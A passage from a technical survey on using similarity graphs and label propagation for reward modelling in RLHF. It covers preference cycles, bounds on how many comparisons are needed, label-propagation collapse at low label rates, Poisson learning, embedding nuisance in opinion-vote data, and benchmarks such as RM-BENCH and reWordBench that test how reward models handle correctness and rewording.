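Suppose the strengths are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 1 for A over C, with equal weights. For any scores to fit exactly, the third strength would have to be 4, the sum of the first two. The best scores are 1, 0 and −1, which predict strengths of 1, 1 and 2. The differences between the actual and predicted strengths form a cycle of strength 1 from A to B to C and back to A. The squared strengths add up to 9, of which the scores account for 6 and the cycle for 3. A third of the total is therefore inconsistent with any scores, although the order A, B, C agrees with all three preferences. In a perfect cycle with equal strengths, the best scores would all be equal and would account for none of the total.

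HodgeRank also separates inconsistency within triangles (curl) from inconsistency that appears only around longer loops (the harmonic part). According to Jiang and colleagues, a large curl with a small harmonic part suggests that the order of closely ranked items is unreliable but that of widely separated items can still be trusted. For cases where every pair has a winner, *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) uses a simpler index that runs from near 0, when cyclic triples are as common as possible, to near 1, when there are almost none.

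Preferences can form a cycle even when every labeller is consistent, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that three labellers are enough to produce one. If they rank three responses as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. The paper shows that a reward model can match the majority's preferences only if those preferences contain no such cycle. In this example, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts 50% for each pair when the observed share is 67%. Adding a smoothness penalty doesn't change the scores, because equal scores already have zero energy.

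It is unclear how common cycles are among people judging texts. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) finds them in up to 6.7% of samples from strong AI judges and attributes them mainly to random error. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 10.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on responses from two public datasets. Both figures describe AI judgements. A human dataset with one comparison per prompt cannot reveal cycles, because its comparison graph has no loops.

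*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a cyclic term to the ordinary score difference, and this term changes sign when the two responses are swapped. On synthetic data that mixed a ranking with cycles, the resulting model learned faster and predicted more accurately than an earlier model that also allows cycles but has no separate score. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the reported gain with one small base model was only 1.23%. This is weak evidence about human cycles, but it suggests that scores capture most of what that benchmark measures. Label propagation also shrinks the gaps between similar responses, which is probably a more serious problem for it than cycles.

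### How many comparisons, and between which responses

If neighbours really do have similar scores, a similarity graph should reduce the number of comparisons people have to make. Saha and colleagues make this precise. They assume that some set of scores f reproduces the true ranking and satisfies

|f_i − f_j| ≤ c

for every edge of the graph, where c is a small constant. A low value of fᵀLf is one way to express the same idea. In their example, A and B are thrillers and C is a comedy. Someone who prefers A to C will probably prefer B to C as well, so there may be no need to ask.

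Ranking n items from randomly chosen pairs can take on the order of n² comparisons if nothing is assumed about the ranking. Saha and colleagues prove that, with a suitable graph, on the order of (n²χ)^(2/3) comparisons are enough. Here χ, the chromatic number of the complement graph, is the smallest number of groups the items can be divided into so that all items within a group are neighbours of each other. For 1,000 items, ignoring constant factors, this gives 10,000 comparisons if all the items form one group, about 46,000 if they form ten, and about 100,000 for a random graph with a fixed edge probability. If the graph has no edges, χ = n and the bound is again n², so there is no saving.

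The theorem assumes a single true ranking and error-free comparisons, so it does not cover preference data in which labellers make mistakes or disagree. It guarantees that the share of wrongly ordered pairs shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the ranking may still contain errors. It also proves only that a suitable embedding of the graph exists. With a single group, the graph joins every item to every other and so does not show which items are more alike, which means the advantage has to come from the choice of embedding.

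Saha and colleagues also list an earlier result for random pairs under the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only on the order of n log n comparisons and no similarity graph. For 1,000 items that is about 6,900 comparisons, fewer than their own result requires in its best case, although the two results rest on different assumptions. Both draw pairs from the whole collection, while preference labels compare responses to the same prompt. In experiments on simulated graphs with 30 nodes and on real datasets, *Pref-Rank* made fewer errors than earlier methods, including one based on the Laplacian. Neither the theoretical results nor the experiments test whether people have similar preferences for similar responses.

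The choice of pairs matters as well as their number. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, show that, for large and well-connected comparison graphs, the error in the estimated gap between i and j is at most of the order

√(R_ij log n) + (log n)²/λ₂.

R_ij is the effective resistance between the two responses, the resistance one would measure between them if every comparison were a one-ohm resistor. λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, is larger when the graph is better connected. The result assumes that the true scores lie within a bounded range.

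Resistances in series add up, while parallel paths lower the total. Suppose a prompt has eight responses and the budget allows seven comparisons. Comparing them in a chain gives a resistance of 7 between the two ends. Comparing one response with each of the others gives at most 2 between any pair, which makes the first term of the bound about half as large as with the chain. Making all 28 possible comparisons would reduce the resistance between every pair to 0.25. Eight responses are too few for the theorem to apply, so these numbers only illustrate the effect. The resistance between responses to different prompts is infinite because no chain of comparisons connects them.

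Chen considers the case where people can compare only nearby items. If n items lie in a line and people compare each with those up to r places away, the score gap between distant items is nearly as easy to estimate as the gap between close ones once r reaches about √n. For 10,000 items this is about 100 places, ignoring constants. A ranking can therefore still be accurate when people compare only fairly similar responses. Adding a smoothness penalty could still cause problems, because it shrinks the gap most between near neighbours, and all the labels here compare near neighbours.

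*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses both kinds of edge in a single network. Comparison edges come from preference labels, and similarity edges represent the correlations that a pretrained model already expects between responses. A reward model can judge two responses that nobody has compared by following similarity edges within a cluster and crossing to another cluster on a comparison edge. The paper uses the network to analyse what an ordinary reward model can infer, and does not run label propagation on it.

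They use it to compare labelling independently sampled responses with labelling responses from a tree, in which several responses share an opening and then diverge. In their theory, the tree reduces uncertainty more when the task is diverse, labels are scarce and similarity edges are imprecise. If a similarity edge determines a neighbour's reward almost exactly, independent sampling does better on such a task.

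For each of three tasks (conversation, dialogue summaries and school mathematics), Qiu and colleagues trained reward models on about 20,000 pairs of each kind, then used the reward models to train language models. The language models from the tree data won 74% of comparisons on conversation, 63% on mathematics and 58% on summaries, an average of 65%. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels and judged the main comparisons, so these results reflect AI judgements. If people's preferences are similar to GPT-4's, the most useful comparisons may be between responses that share much of their text, but a similarity graph would tend to give those responses similar scores.

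## What happens when labels are very few

Label propagation can fail even when similar responses have similar labels. If very few nodes are labelled, nearly all the others receive almost the same value, with sharp spikes at the labelled nodes. Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009), in *Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning*, proved that this happens in two or more dimensions when the number of labels stays fixed and the number of unlabelled points grows without limit. Adding unlabelled data then makes the predictions worse, although the method is meant to benefit from it.

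In one simulation, Nadler and colleagues used 3,000 points in two clusters, one for each class, with two points in each cluster labelled −1 or +1. The exact solution was nearly flat, and a cut-off of zero misclassified 45% of the points. A well-chosen cut-off gave sensible results, but it is hard to find without knowing how large each class is. Stopping the repeated averaging after 1,000 rounds, before it had converged, gave a much lower error of 17%.

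### Why the values flatten

Suppose 50,000 responses form two equal clusters, one of good responses and one of bad. At each step, a random walk moves to a random response in the same cluster 99% of the time and in the other cluster 1% of the time, so the labels are very smooth. People have labelled six responses good and four bad. A walk takes about 5,000 steps on average to reach a labelled response and switches clusters about 50 times before it does, so its starting point has almost no influence on where it stops. Propagation gives each unlabelled good response a value of 0.604 and each unlabelled bad one 0.594, so a cut-off of 0.5 labels them all good.

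After many steps, the chance that a walk is at a particular node depends only on that node's degree. Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe (2020), in *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates*, therefore approximate the common value by

f ≈ Σ d_i y_i / Σ d_i,

where both sums run over the labelled nodes and y_i is the known label. This is 0.6 in the example, where all degrees are equal. In a real graph, one labelled response with unusually many neighbours can shift the value of nearly every other response.

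The flat solution also has a very low Dirichlet energy. Its constant part has zero energy, so only the spikes contribute. Suppose a spike in d-dimensional space changes in value by 1 over a small distance r. Its squared slope is 1/r² and it fills a volume proportional to r^d, so its energy is proportional to r^(d−2). In three or more dimensions, this goes to zero as the spike narrows. In two dimensions, the energy can still go to zero, but the spike needs a more gradual, logarithmic shape. Narrowing a spike raises its energy only in one dimension, where the algorithm interpolates sensibly between labels. Allowing the solution to depart from the known labels with a penalty doesn't help, as Nadler and colleagues point out, because the spiky solution already matches every label.

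### How many labels prevent the collapse

A developer can buy more labels as the pool grows. Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe study how many are needed when the graph joins all points within a distance ε of each other, in a dataset about 1 unit wide. They find a threshold at ε² for the label rate β, the fraction of points that are labelled. If β is much larger than ε², the propagated values approach a smooth function that agrees with the labels, and if β is much smaller, they approach a constant.

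The random walk explains this threshold. A walk takes about 1/β steps to reach a label. Each step covers about ε, but the steps go in random directions, so after t steps the walk is only about ε√t from its start. It therefore stops about ε/√β from where it began. When β is much larger than ε², this distance is small and each value is an average of nearby labels.

Calder and Drenska reach the same threshold by comparing energies. In a graph of n nodes with about k neighbours each, a smooth function changes by about ε along an edge, so its energy is about ε² for each of roughly nk edges. A spiky function has energy of about 1 for each of the βnk edges that touch a labelled node. The smooth function has lower energy when β exceeds ε².

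The theorems behind the threshold assume idealised data. The points come independently from a smooth density on one connected region with no empty gaps, and the labelled points are a random selection with error-free labels that vary smoothly. The theorems also assume that ε shrinks to zero as the data grow. The values are guaranteed to stay informative only if a typical neighbourhood contains well over log n labelled points. Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe conjecture that this last condition is unnecessary but could not prove it.

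They also ran standard propagation on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Overall, the error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, as the theory predicts, but it fell slowly at one or two labels per digit, much faster between 4 and 16, and slowly again above 64. The error was lower with 10 neighbours per image than with 20 or 30.

### Poisson learning

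*Poisson Learning* (Calder, Cook and colleagues, 2020) found that nearly flat values can still contain useful information. In the two-cluster example, every good response has a higher value than every unlabelled bad one, so the order is right and only the cut-off is wrong. On MNIST with one label per digit, standard propagation classified 16% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Subtracting the common value from each class's column before choosing the class with the largest value raised the accuracy to 85.9%.

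Poisson learning builds this correction into the method. With labels of 1 and 0, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the mean of the known labels from each known label to get b_i, and set b_i = 0 for unlabelled nodes. The b_i then sum to zero.
2. Start every node at 0, including the labelled ones.
3. Replace each node's value with the weighted average of its neighbours' values plus b_i/d_i.
4. Repeat until walks from the labelled nodes would have spread over the whole graph in proportion to degree. This usually took 100 to 500 rounds in the experiments.
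5. Label a node good if its value is positive and bad if it is negative. With several classes, keep a column for each and choose the largest, adjusting for the sizes of the classes if necessary.

The final values satisfy Lf = b, and the condition Σ d_i f_i = 0 fixes their overall level. For the four-node chain with A labelled good and D labelled bad, b is 0.5 at A and −0.5 at D. The solution is 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75 for A, B, C and D, so B is classified as good and C as bad, as under standard propagation. A's value is 0.75 rather than its label of 1, so the results are useful for ranking or classifying but not as scores on the original scale.

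In random-walk terms, the walks now start at the labelled nodes, and each visit to a node adds the b_i of the walk's starting point. Early visits are mostly to nodes near the start. After many steps, a walk's chance of being at any given node no longer depends on where it started. Because the b_i sum to zero, the contributions from these later steps cancel, and only the early, informative steps affect the result.

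Calder, Cook and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, FashionMNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), each with ten classes. The table gives the average percentage of correct labels over 100 random choices of the labelled images.

| Images | Method | 1 label per class | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 16.1 | 28.2 | 42.0 | 57.8 | 69.5 |
| MNIST | Poisson | 90.2 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
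| FashionMNIST | Standard | 18.4 | 32.5 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| FashionMNIST | Poisson | 60.8 | 66.1 | 69.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 10.4 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 12.9 | 14.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Poisson | 40.7 | 46.5 | 49.9 | 52.3 | 53.8 |

*Interface Laplace Learning* (2024) gives nearly the same figures for MNIST with one label per digit, 16.73% and 90.58%. With so few labels, standard propagation did worse than copying the label of the nearest labelled image in the graph, which was right 55.8% of the time. Standard propagation improved as labels were added, and its accuracy rose to about 95% on MNIST with 16 labels per digit, a label rate of 0.23%.

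These experiments used class labels, but the method can also use comparisons. A developer could set b to +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, which sum to zero without any subtraction. With a single comparison, the fitted gap between the two responses equals their effective resistance in the similarity graph. Close neighbours have low resistance, so the method would still shrink the gap between similar responses.

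Propagating over difference vectors can avoid the misplaced cut-off without Poisson learning. If the developer enters every comparison in both orders, the labels average zero, and the values flatten towards zero too. Their signs can still predict the winners, but the values may be too small to show how confident the developer should be in each prediction.

### Reweighting and higher powers

Another repair is to strengthen the edges around labelled nodes, so that walks reach a label sooner. The weighted nonlocal Laplacian of Shi, Osher and Zhu multiplies the weights of edges that touch a labelled node by the ratio of unlabelled to labelled nodes. It was 55.8% accurate with one label per digit and 94.6% with five in the MNIST tests of Calder, Cook and colleagues. However, Calder and Slepčev prove in *Properly-Weighted Graph Laplacian for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) that it too collapses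 as the dataset grows while the number of labels stays fixed. It strengthens only the immediate neighbourhood of each label, and this neighbourhood shrinks as the points become denser.

Calder and Slepčev instead strengthen edges over a wider region, by the factor

1 + (r₀/r)^α,

where r is the distance to the nearest labelled point and r₀ sets the range. This changes the energy of a narrow spike from about r^(d−2) to about r^(d−2−α), which no longer vanishes as the spike narrows if α is greater than d − 2. They prove that the solution then stays informative however few labels there are. On MNIST, their method did better than standard propagation and about as well as the weighted nonlocal Laplacian.

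The p-Laplacian penalizes steep changes more heavily by replacing the squared differences in the Dirichlet energy with |f_i − f_j|^p, where p > 2. A spike's energy is then proportional to r^(d−p), so narrow spikes have high energy only if p > d. Calder and Drenska explain that nε^p must also be small when the number of labels is fixed, and they describe a version of the method that avoids this condition. For larger numbers of labels, Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe prove that the values collapse if β is much smaller than ε^p. For p > 2, it is still mostly a conjecture that a larger β is enough to prevent this. The equations are also nonlinear, so they take longer to solve. On MNIST, the p-Laplacian's accuracy was 72.3% with one label per digit and 91.9% with five, lower than that of Poisson learning in both cases.

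Preventing spikes does not guarantee correct labels. Calder and Drenska compared several methods on a standard toy problem, two interlocking crescents of points. Poisson learning did best even though, unlike the p-Laplacian, it did not yet have a rigorous guarantee against collapse.

With so few labels, a single wrong one can also cause large errors. In the two-cluster example, one misclick would move the common value by 0.1, ten times the gap between good and bad responses. *Robust Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning via p-Conductances* (2025) finds no earlier method designed explicitly for corrupted labels and proposes one that generalises both Poisson learning and the p-Laplacian.

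### High-dimensional embeddings

The conditions on p and α are very demanding for text embeddings. A small embedding model with d = 384 coordinates needs p above 384 or α above 382. With α = 382, halving the distance to a labelled response would multiply the extra weight by about 10^115. A very large p is also impractical, because as p grows, a node's value approaches the midpoint between its neighbours' highest and lowest values, and the other neighbours stop mattering. Cabannes, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming the curse of dimensionality with Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning*, warn that such high powers are likely to make the method unstable.

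More unlabelled data helps little. Covering a d-dimensional unit cube takes on the order of ε^(−d) balls of radius ε, so in high dimensions even a large pool leaves most regions nearly empty. According to Cabannes and colleagues, the error in estimating the ideal smoothness penalty from a graph of n responses therefore falls only as n^(−1/d). Halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many responses in ten dimensions, and more than 10^115 times as many in 384.

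One proposal is to add a second penalty that restricts the scores to very smooth functions of the embedding. If the true scores have m derivatives, the error can fall roughly as n_L^(−m/d), where n_L is the number of labels and d is the dimension, so extra smoothness compensates for a high dimension. Kernel methods implement this by learning a function of the embedding instead of a separate value for each node. Such smoothness is a strong assumption for preferences, because a very smooth function would have to give the true and false Moon-landing sentences nearly the same score.

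Nadler and colleagues discuss a different restriction, which allows only combinations of the Laplacian's first few eigenvectors, the smoothest patterns on the graph. A developer then fits a few coefficients to the labels. This method does not collapse as unlabelled data grow, but it works only if those patterns can express the true labels, which they can when the classes form dense clusters separated by sparse regions.

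The number of coordinates probably overstates the difficulty. *Convergence rates for Poisson learning to a Poisson equation with measure data* (2024) explains that graph-based learning builds on the manifold hypothesis that data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. The relevant d would then be the dimension of that surface, which is usually unknown for a pool of responses.

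### 500 labels for 50,000 responses

Labelling 500 of 50,000 responses gives a label rate of 1%. Up to a constant, the average number of neighbours is nε^d. With 10 neighbours per response, ε² is therefore about (10/50,000)^(2/d). Setting the label rate equal to ε² gives a threshold of 10 labels in two dimensions, about 170 in three, 710 in four and 9,100 in ten. By this rough estimate, 500 labels are enough only if the responses vary in at most three dimensions.

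The image tests suggest that propagation needs far fewer labels than this when classes form clear clusters. Calder, Cook and colleagues built their MNIST graph from 20-dimensional embeddings, for which the same formula would require labels on about 40% of the images. Standard propagation reached about 95% accuracy with labels on 0.23%. The digits probably vary in fewer than 20 dimensions, and they form clusters separated by gaps, a case the theorems exclude. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10, where standard propagation reached 55% with 0.67% of the images labelled and 63% with 1.33%, compared with 50% and 53% for copying the nearest label.

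Neither the theorems nor the image tests involve human preferences. For a pool of responses, the result depends heavily on how often the graph's edges connect good responses to bad ones. Suppose the two clusters of 25,000 now have 300 good labels and 200 bad ones, perhaps because the developer mostly sent labellers a stronger model's responses. If 1% of steps cross between the clusters, good responses get a value of 0.73 and bad ones 0.41, so a cut-off of 0.5 separates them. If 10% cross, the values are 0.61 and 0.58, and the same cut-off labels every unlabelled response good, even though neighbour agreement is still 90%.

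At this budget, a developer should therefore rank the responses or centre the labels instead of using a fixed cut-off. Poisson learning can do this with little compute. It took about 8 seconds on a laptop for 70,000 images once the graph existed. It can't help if the labels are not smooth, and smoothness is hard to check with 500 labels because only about 25 to 50 edges would join two labelled responses.

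## Whether similar responses are preferred alike

The most direct evidence on whether people like similar texts about equally comes from votes on political opinions, not from judgements of chatbot answers. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) studies online deliberation, in which participants write their views on a topic and vote on each other's. An organiser could try to predict the missing votes by embedding all the texts and assuming that people agree with statements close to their own. Label propagation makes a similar assumption about responses.

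### Votes on opinion statements

The study covers 11 datasets with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. Five datasets, on topics such as Brexit and Seattle's minimum wage, come from Polis, a platform where people post short comments and vote to agree or disagree with them. Three, on campus protests, foreign intervention and the right to assemble, come from Remesh, a similar platform with more substantial comments. The other three are surveys, two about abortion and one about chatbot personalization, in which people wrote an opinion and then rated AI-generated statements.

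Each participant's own text serves as an anchor, since the participant presumably agrees with it. For the Polis and Remesh data, Blair and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each anchor and every statement that participant had voted on, then divided the pairs into fifths by similarity. Approval rose from each fifth to the next with all four embedding models they tried, and was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the most similar fifth than in the least similar.

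This is evidence that human judgements are smooth, but the effect is modest. Suppose people approved of 60% of all statements and 70% of those in the closest band. Agreement across an edge from an anchor to a statement in that band would then be only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. A graph would keep just the few closest statements, which may agree with the anchor more often than the band as a whole, but five bands are too coarse to show this.

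A second test used triplets, each with an anchor and two statements that the anchor's author had rated differently. An embedding model gets a triplet right if it places the preferred statement closer to the anchor. The four models were right 58% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures weight each dataset equally, so they aren't dominated by the single Polis conversation that supplies 93% of the 1.46 million triplets. The open model sentence-T5-XL did best, at 65.2%, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 62.9%.

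This setting is easier than reward modelling in one respect. Each prediction about a participant starts from a text that participant wrote, so two participants with opposite views don't contradict each other, as they would in a preference dataset that pools many labellers.

### Wording against stance

Two texts may be highly similar because they share an opinion or merely because they share words. To distinguish these cases, Blair and colleagues built 875 hard triplets by having GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts in two ways. One version keeps the stance but changes the vocabulary, and the other keeps most of the words but reverses the stance. One participant had argued that something should be legal because religion has "no place in politics". The reversed version replaced "legal" with "illegal" and "no place" with "a place". Its Sentence-T5-XL similarity to the original was 0.87, compared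 with 0.82 for a version that made the participant's argument in new words.

On these triplets, accuracy fell to 48.3% for sentence-T5-XL, 26.7% for e5-large-v2, 8.2% for all-mpnet-base-v2 and 6.3% for BGE-large. The last two placed the opposite opinion closer in over 90% of triplets. No participant voted on the rewritten statements, so the right answers depend on two assumptions that seem fairly safe: that people prefer their own stance, and that GPT-4o reversed it properly.

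To explain the failure, the study splits each embedding into two perpendicular parts. The preference part carries a text's stance and values on the topic, and the nuisance part carries everything else, such as wording and style. Let a, p and n be the embeddings of the anchor, the preferred statement and the other statement, each of length 1, and let the subscripts S and T mark the preference and nuisance parts. Then

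cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = a_S · (p_S − n_S) + a_T · (p_T − n_T).

The first term on the right is the preference margin and the second is the nuisance margin. Cosine similarity gives them equal weight. In the example about religion, the total is 0.82 − 0.87 = −0.05. A preference margin of 0.10 and a nuisance margin of −0.15 would produce this total, although the actual split is unknown.

In ordinary data the two margins often have the same sign, because people who share a view tend to express it in similar words. Cosine similarity then predicts votes partly by matching wording. The same could happen with chatbot responses. If the better responses in a pool come mostly from one language model with a recognisable style, a graph will connect them and neighbour agreement will be high. Agreement will fall once style no longer predicts quality, for example when reinforcement learning changes how the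 language model writes.

Blair and colleagues conclude that the apparent success of cosine similarity comes almost entirely from nuisance. The failures on their hard triplets prove a somewhat weaker claim, that nuisance can outweigh preference. Because the rewriting makes the nuisance margin about as unfavourable as it can be, these failures don't show how much each part contributes to predicting ordinary votes.

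### An example with 100 coordinates

An embedding can record a preference perfectly and still be a poor guide to which responses people prefer alike. Suppose it has 100 coordinates. One is +1 for responses people like and −1 for responses they dislike. The other 99 describe topic, wording and style, and are independent and normally distributed with variance 1.

For two random responses, the difference in one nuisance coordinate has a variance of 2, so the 99 coordinates produce an average squared distance of 198. The squared difference in one coordinate has a variance of 8, so the standard deviation of the total is √(99 × 8), or about 28. Opposite preferences add (1 − (−1))² = 4 to the squared distance, which is only about a seventh of a standard deviation, so the distance between two responses barely predicts whether people prefer them alike. If a pair is closer than the median pair, the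 chance that both have the same preference value is about 53%, compared with 50% for all pairs.

The nearest neighbours in a large pool share a preference value more often, because a difference of 4 matters more at the extreme end of the distribution. In a pool of 50,000, roughly 70% of a response's ten nearest neighbours would share its value. But this advantage mostly disappears within a few steps of a random walk. If each step had an independent 30% chance of switching to the other value, agreement would be 58% after two steps and 53% after three. With 1% of responses labelled, a walk takes about 100 steps to reach a label.

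A linear rule avoids this difficulty because the sign of the preference coordinate separates the two classes without error. A developer wouldn't know in advance which coordinate to use, but ordinary least squares could find it from 100 labelled responses, because the labels are an exact linear function of the coordinates. Real labels contain mistakes, so in practice the developer would need more. Once the preference coordinate is found, multiplying it by ten also fixes the graph. Opposite preferences then add 400 to the squared distance, about 14 standard deviations, so near neighbours almost always agree.

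Some evidence suggests that real embeddings contain directions of this kind. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared human scores with positions in ordinary word and image embeddings. The scores rose roughly in a straight line along a single direction for attributes such as the sentiment of words, the beauty of photographs and the apparent age of faces. These are ratings of single words and images, and only the photograph scores are close to preferences. The final linear layer of a reward model relies on a similar regularity when it turns a hidden state into a score.

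### Retraining or projecting the embedding

Blair and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the influence of nuisance. The first was to tune the embedding model on hard triplets. In their theoretical argument, they multiply the nuisance margin in the score by a weight λ, where cosine similarity has λ = 1. Suppose that, among triplets with the same preference parts, the nuisance margin on average favours the wrong statement or neither, and favours the wrong one at least some of the time. Then the expected Bradley–Terry loss is higher at λ = 1 than at any smaller λ down to 0, because the loss is a convex function of λ and is already rising at λ = 0, so it keeps rising until λ = 1.

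The training triplets were entirely synthetic. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five opinions on each of 2,000 political and social issues, and GPT-4o rewrote them as before. Tuning sentence-T5-XL took only 750 triplets and less than 20 minutes on one GPU. The researchers stopped before the model fully fitted the triplets, because further training would have given nuisance a negative weight and made the model favour statements with unfamiliar wording. The table shows the percentage of triplets each model ranked correctly before and after tuning.

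| Embedding model | Votes, before | Votes, after | Hard triplets, before | Hard triplets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 68.6 | 48.3 | 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 63.0 | 26.7 | 78.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 61.1 | 6.3 | 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 8.2 | 27.4 |

The improvement on hard triplets is large, but GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples with the same instructions. The gain on real votes was much smaller, at 2.0 points with sentence-T5-XL and equal weight for each participant, and predictions became less accurate for 31% of participants. Tuning brought no reliable gain on the chatbot survey, the topic closest to reward modelling. Hard triplets weren't necessary for about half of the improvement on votes. Training on synthetic triplets in which stance and wording agree raised accuracy on votes to 67.0%, but reached only 59.3% on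 the hard set.

The second repair leaves the embedding model unchanged and uses real votes on the topic in question. It learns a matrix L that turns each embedding into 20 numbers, and gives statement x the score

−‖Lᵀa − Lᵀx‖²

for a participant whose own text has the embedding a. The participant should therefore prefer the statement whose 20 numbers are closer to their own. Averaged over the 11 datasets, this projection predicted 77.6% of choices on real votes. It also ranked 81.1% of the hard triplets correctly, although it had seen none in training.

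The projection needed only about 50 labelled triplets per topic to overtake the tuned model on real votes, and gains from adding more had levelled off by about 1,000. Replacing the matrix with a small neural network lowered accuracy to 73.5% on votes and 66.5% on hard triplets. This suggests that the original embedding contains much of the relevant information in roughly linear form, as in the 100-coordinate example. Applying the projection to the tuned model barely changed accuracy on votes, at 78.0%, but raised accuracy on hard triplets to 87.4%.

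The test that most resembles a similarity graph gave less encouraging results. Blair and colleagues clustered the Remesh participants by the embeddings of their comments. Participants' approval was higher for comments from their own cluster, by an average of 5.6 percentage points with the original embedding, 6.7 with the tuned one and 6.6 with the projection. Better ranking of individual statements therefore produced only slightly more agreement within clusters.

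The projection is still the more promising repair for a developer with 500 labels, which would cover ten topics at 50 labels each. But chatbot prompts span far more topics, and this study did not test whether one projection works across many of them. The graph may also be unnecessary, because a fitted projection predicts preferences between unlabelled statements directly. Adding a graph would help only if it captured something the linear rule misses.

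### Answers that differ in one detail

Unlike opinion statements, which differ mainly in stance, two chatbot answers may differ only in whether a detail is right. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on such pairs. For 129 chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and the researchers then induced it to write a version with factual errors. Human annotators checked both. For 529 mathematics problems and 228 programming tasks, the researchers sampled several solutions, checked them using known answers and test programs, and kept one right and one wrong. Another 441 prompts concern safety, where the better response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming.

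Every response comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings and other formatting. Each pair can therefore be compared in nine ways, which are grouped as Easy when the better response has the richer style, Normal when the styles match, and Hard when the worse response has the richer style. Apart from the safety prompts, the benchmark measures correctness that can be checked. The annotators verified facts and did not say which answer they liked.

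A score that changes little between similarly worded responses can't pass this test reliably, for the same reason it can't separate the true and false Moon-landing sentences. On a similarity graph, accidental differences would determine which answer scored higher. On Hard comparisons, the result would depend largely on whether the labelled good responses nearby happened to be long and formatted.

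Trained reward models from 2024 had a similar weakness, even though they don't average over a graph. One scored three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. It gave 4.48 to a correct sentence, 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores imply a 50.2% chance that people prefer the correct sentence to the short wrong one, and a 46% chance that they prefer it to the long one.

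The highest-scoring of nearly 40 reward models was right on 89.0% of Easy comparisons, 74.7% of Normal ones and 46.6% of Hard ones. On Hard comparisons in mathematics it was right on only 28.4%, so it usually preferred the better-presented wrong solution.

Human preferences may vary less than correctness does between similarly worded responses. A labeller who doesn't know how superposition differs from entanglement has no reason to prefer the correct sentence, and might well choose the longer one. Spreading such people's labels between true and false versions of a sentence could predict their choices quite accurately, but it would also teach a reward model to ignore the error. *RM-BENCH* shows that correctness is not smooth over wording, but how closely human preferences follow correctness depends on who does the labelling and how carefully they check.

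### Rewordings that should not matter

*reWordBench*, the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, tests the opposite kind of edit, which changes the text but should not change which response is better. It applies 28 transformations to an earlier benchmark, RewardBench. Some are mechanical, such as putting spaces around punctuation or enclosing the prompt and response in quotation marks. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases and repeated translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets particular subjects, for example by renaming the variables in a program.

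All ten leading reward models in the test lost accuracy, and some fell below 50% under certain transformations. In the mathematics section of RewardBench, the correct solutions happen to always put the final answer in a box, while the wrong ones put it under a heading. One transformation swapped the two formats, and accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. The classifier that ranked first on the original texts lost that position under 18 of the 28 transformations.

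Smoothness is the right requirement here, but the trained reward models violate it. This result concerns the models' scores. People may still judge two paraphrases alike, so it is no argument against passing a human label from a response to its paraphrase. A reward model can also be smooth without reflecting anyone's preferences. For example, a model that gave every response the same score would be perfectly stable under rewording. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this in models that score the steps of a mathematical solution. Their scores barely changed under rewording, but the models detected corrupted reasoning only unevenly.

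Sensitivity to rewording also occurs outside chatbots. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) took 2,390 recordings of real robots and reworded the instruction while keeping the recording fixed. Models that interpret both images and text then scored the robot's progress from 1 to 5. When the rewording only replaced words with synonyms, general-purpose models gave the same recording both a failing and a successful score in 5% to 59% of cases. When it turned an action into a goal or the reverse, the range was 16% to 61%. Two smaller models trained specifically to score robot recordings contradicted themselves in this way in only 3% to 11% of cases across all types of rewording. A robot's progress can be checked, so these contradictions are errors, not differences in taste.

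### Paraphrase edges

The remedy of Wu and colleagues amounts to a smoothness penalty on a very restricted graph. They asked a language model to paraphrase each training response y, which gave a second text y′, and minimised

(f(y) − s)² + α (f(y) − f(y′))²,

where f is the reward model's score, s is the human score in the training data, and α was usually 10. The second term, summed over the training data, is the Dirichlet energy of a graph whose only edges join each response to its own paraphrase. Embeddings play no part in choosing these edges, so the false Moon-landing sentence would have no edge to the true one unless the paraphrasing model made a mistake.

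The penalty also helped with edits the model had not seen in training. The table gives accuracy on the original RewardBench texts and average accuracy across all the transformations.

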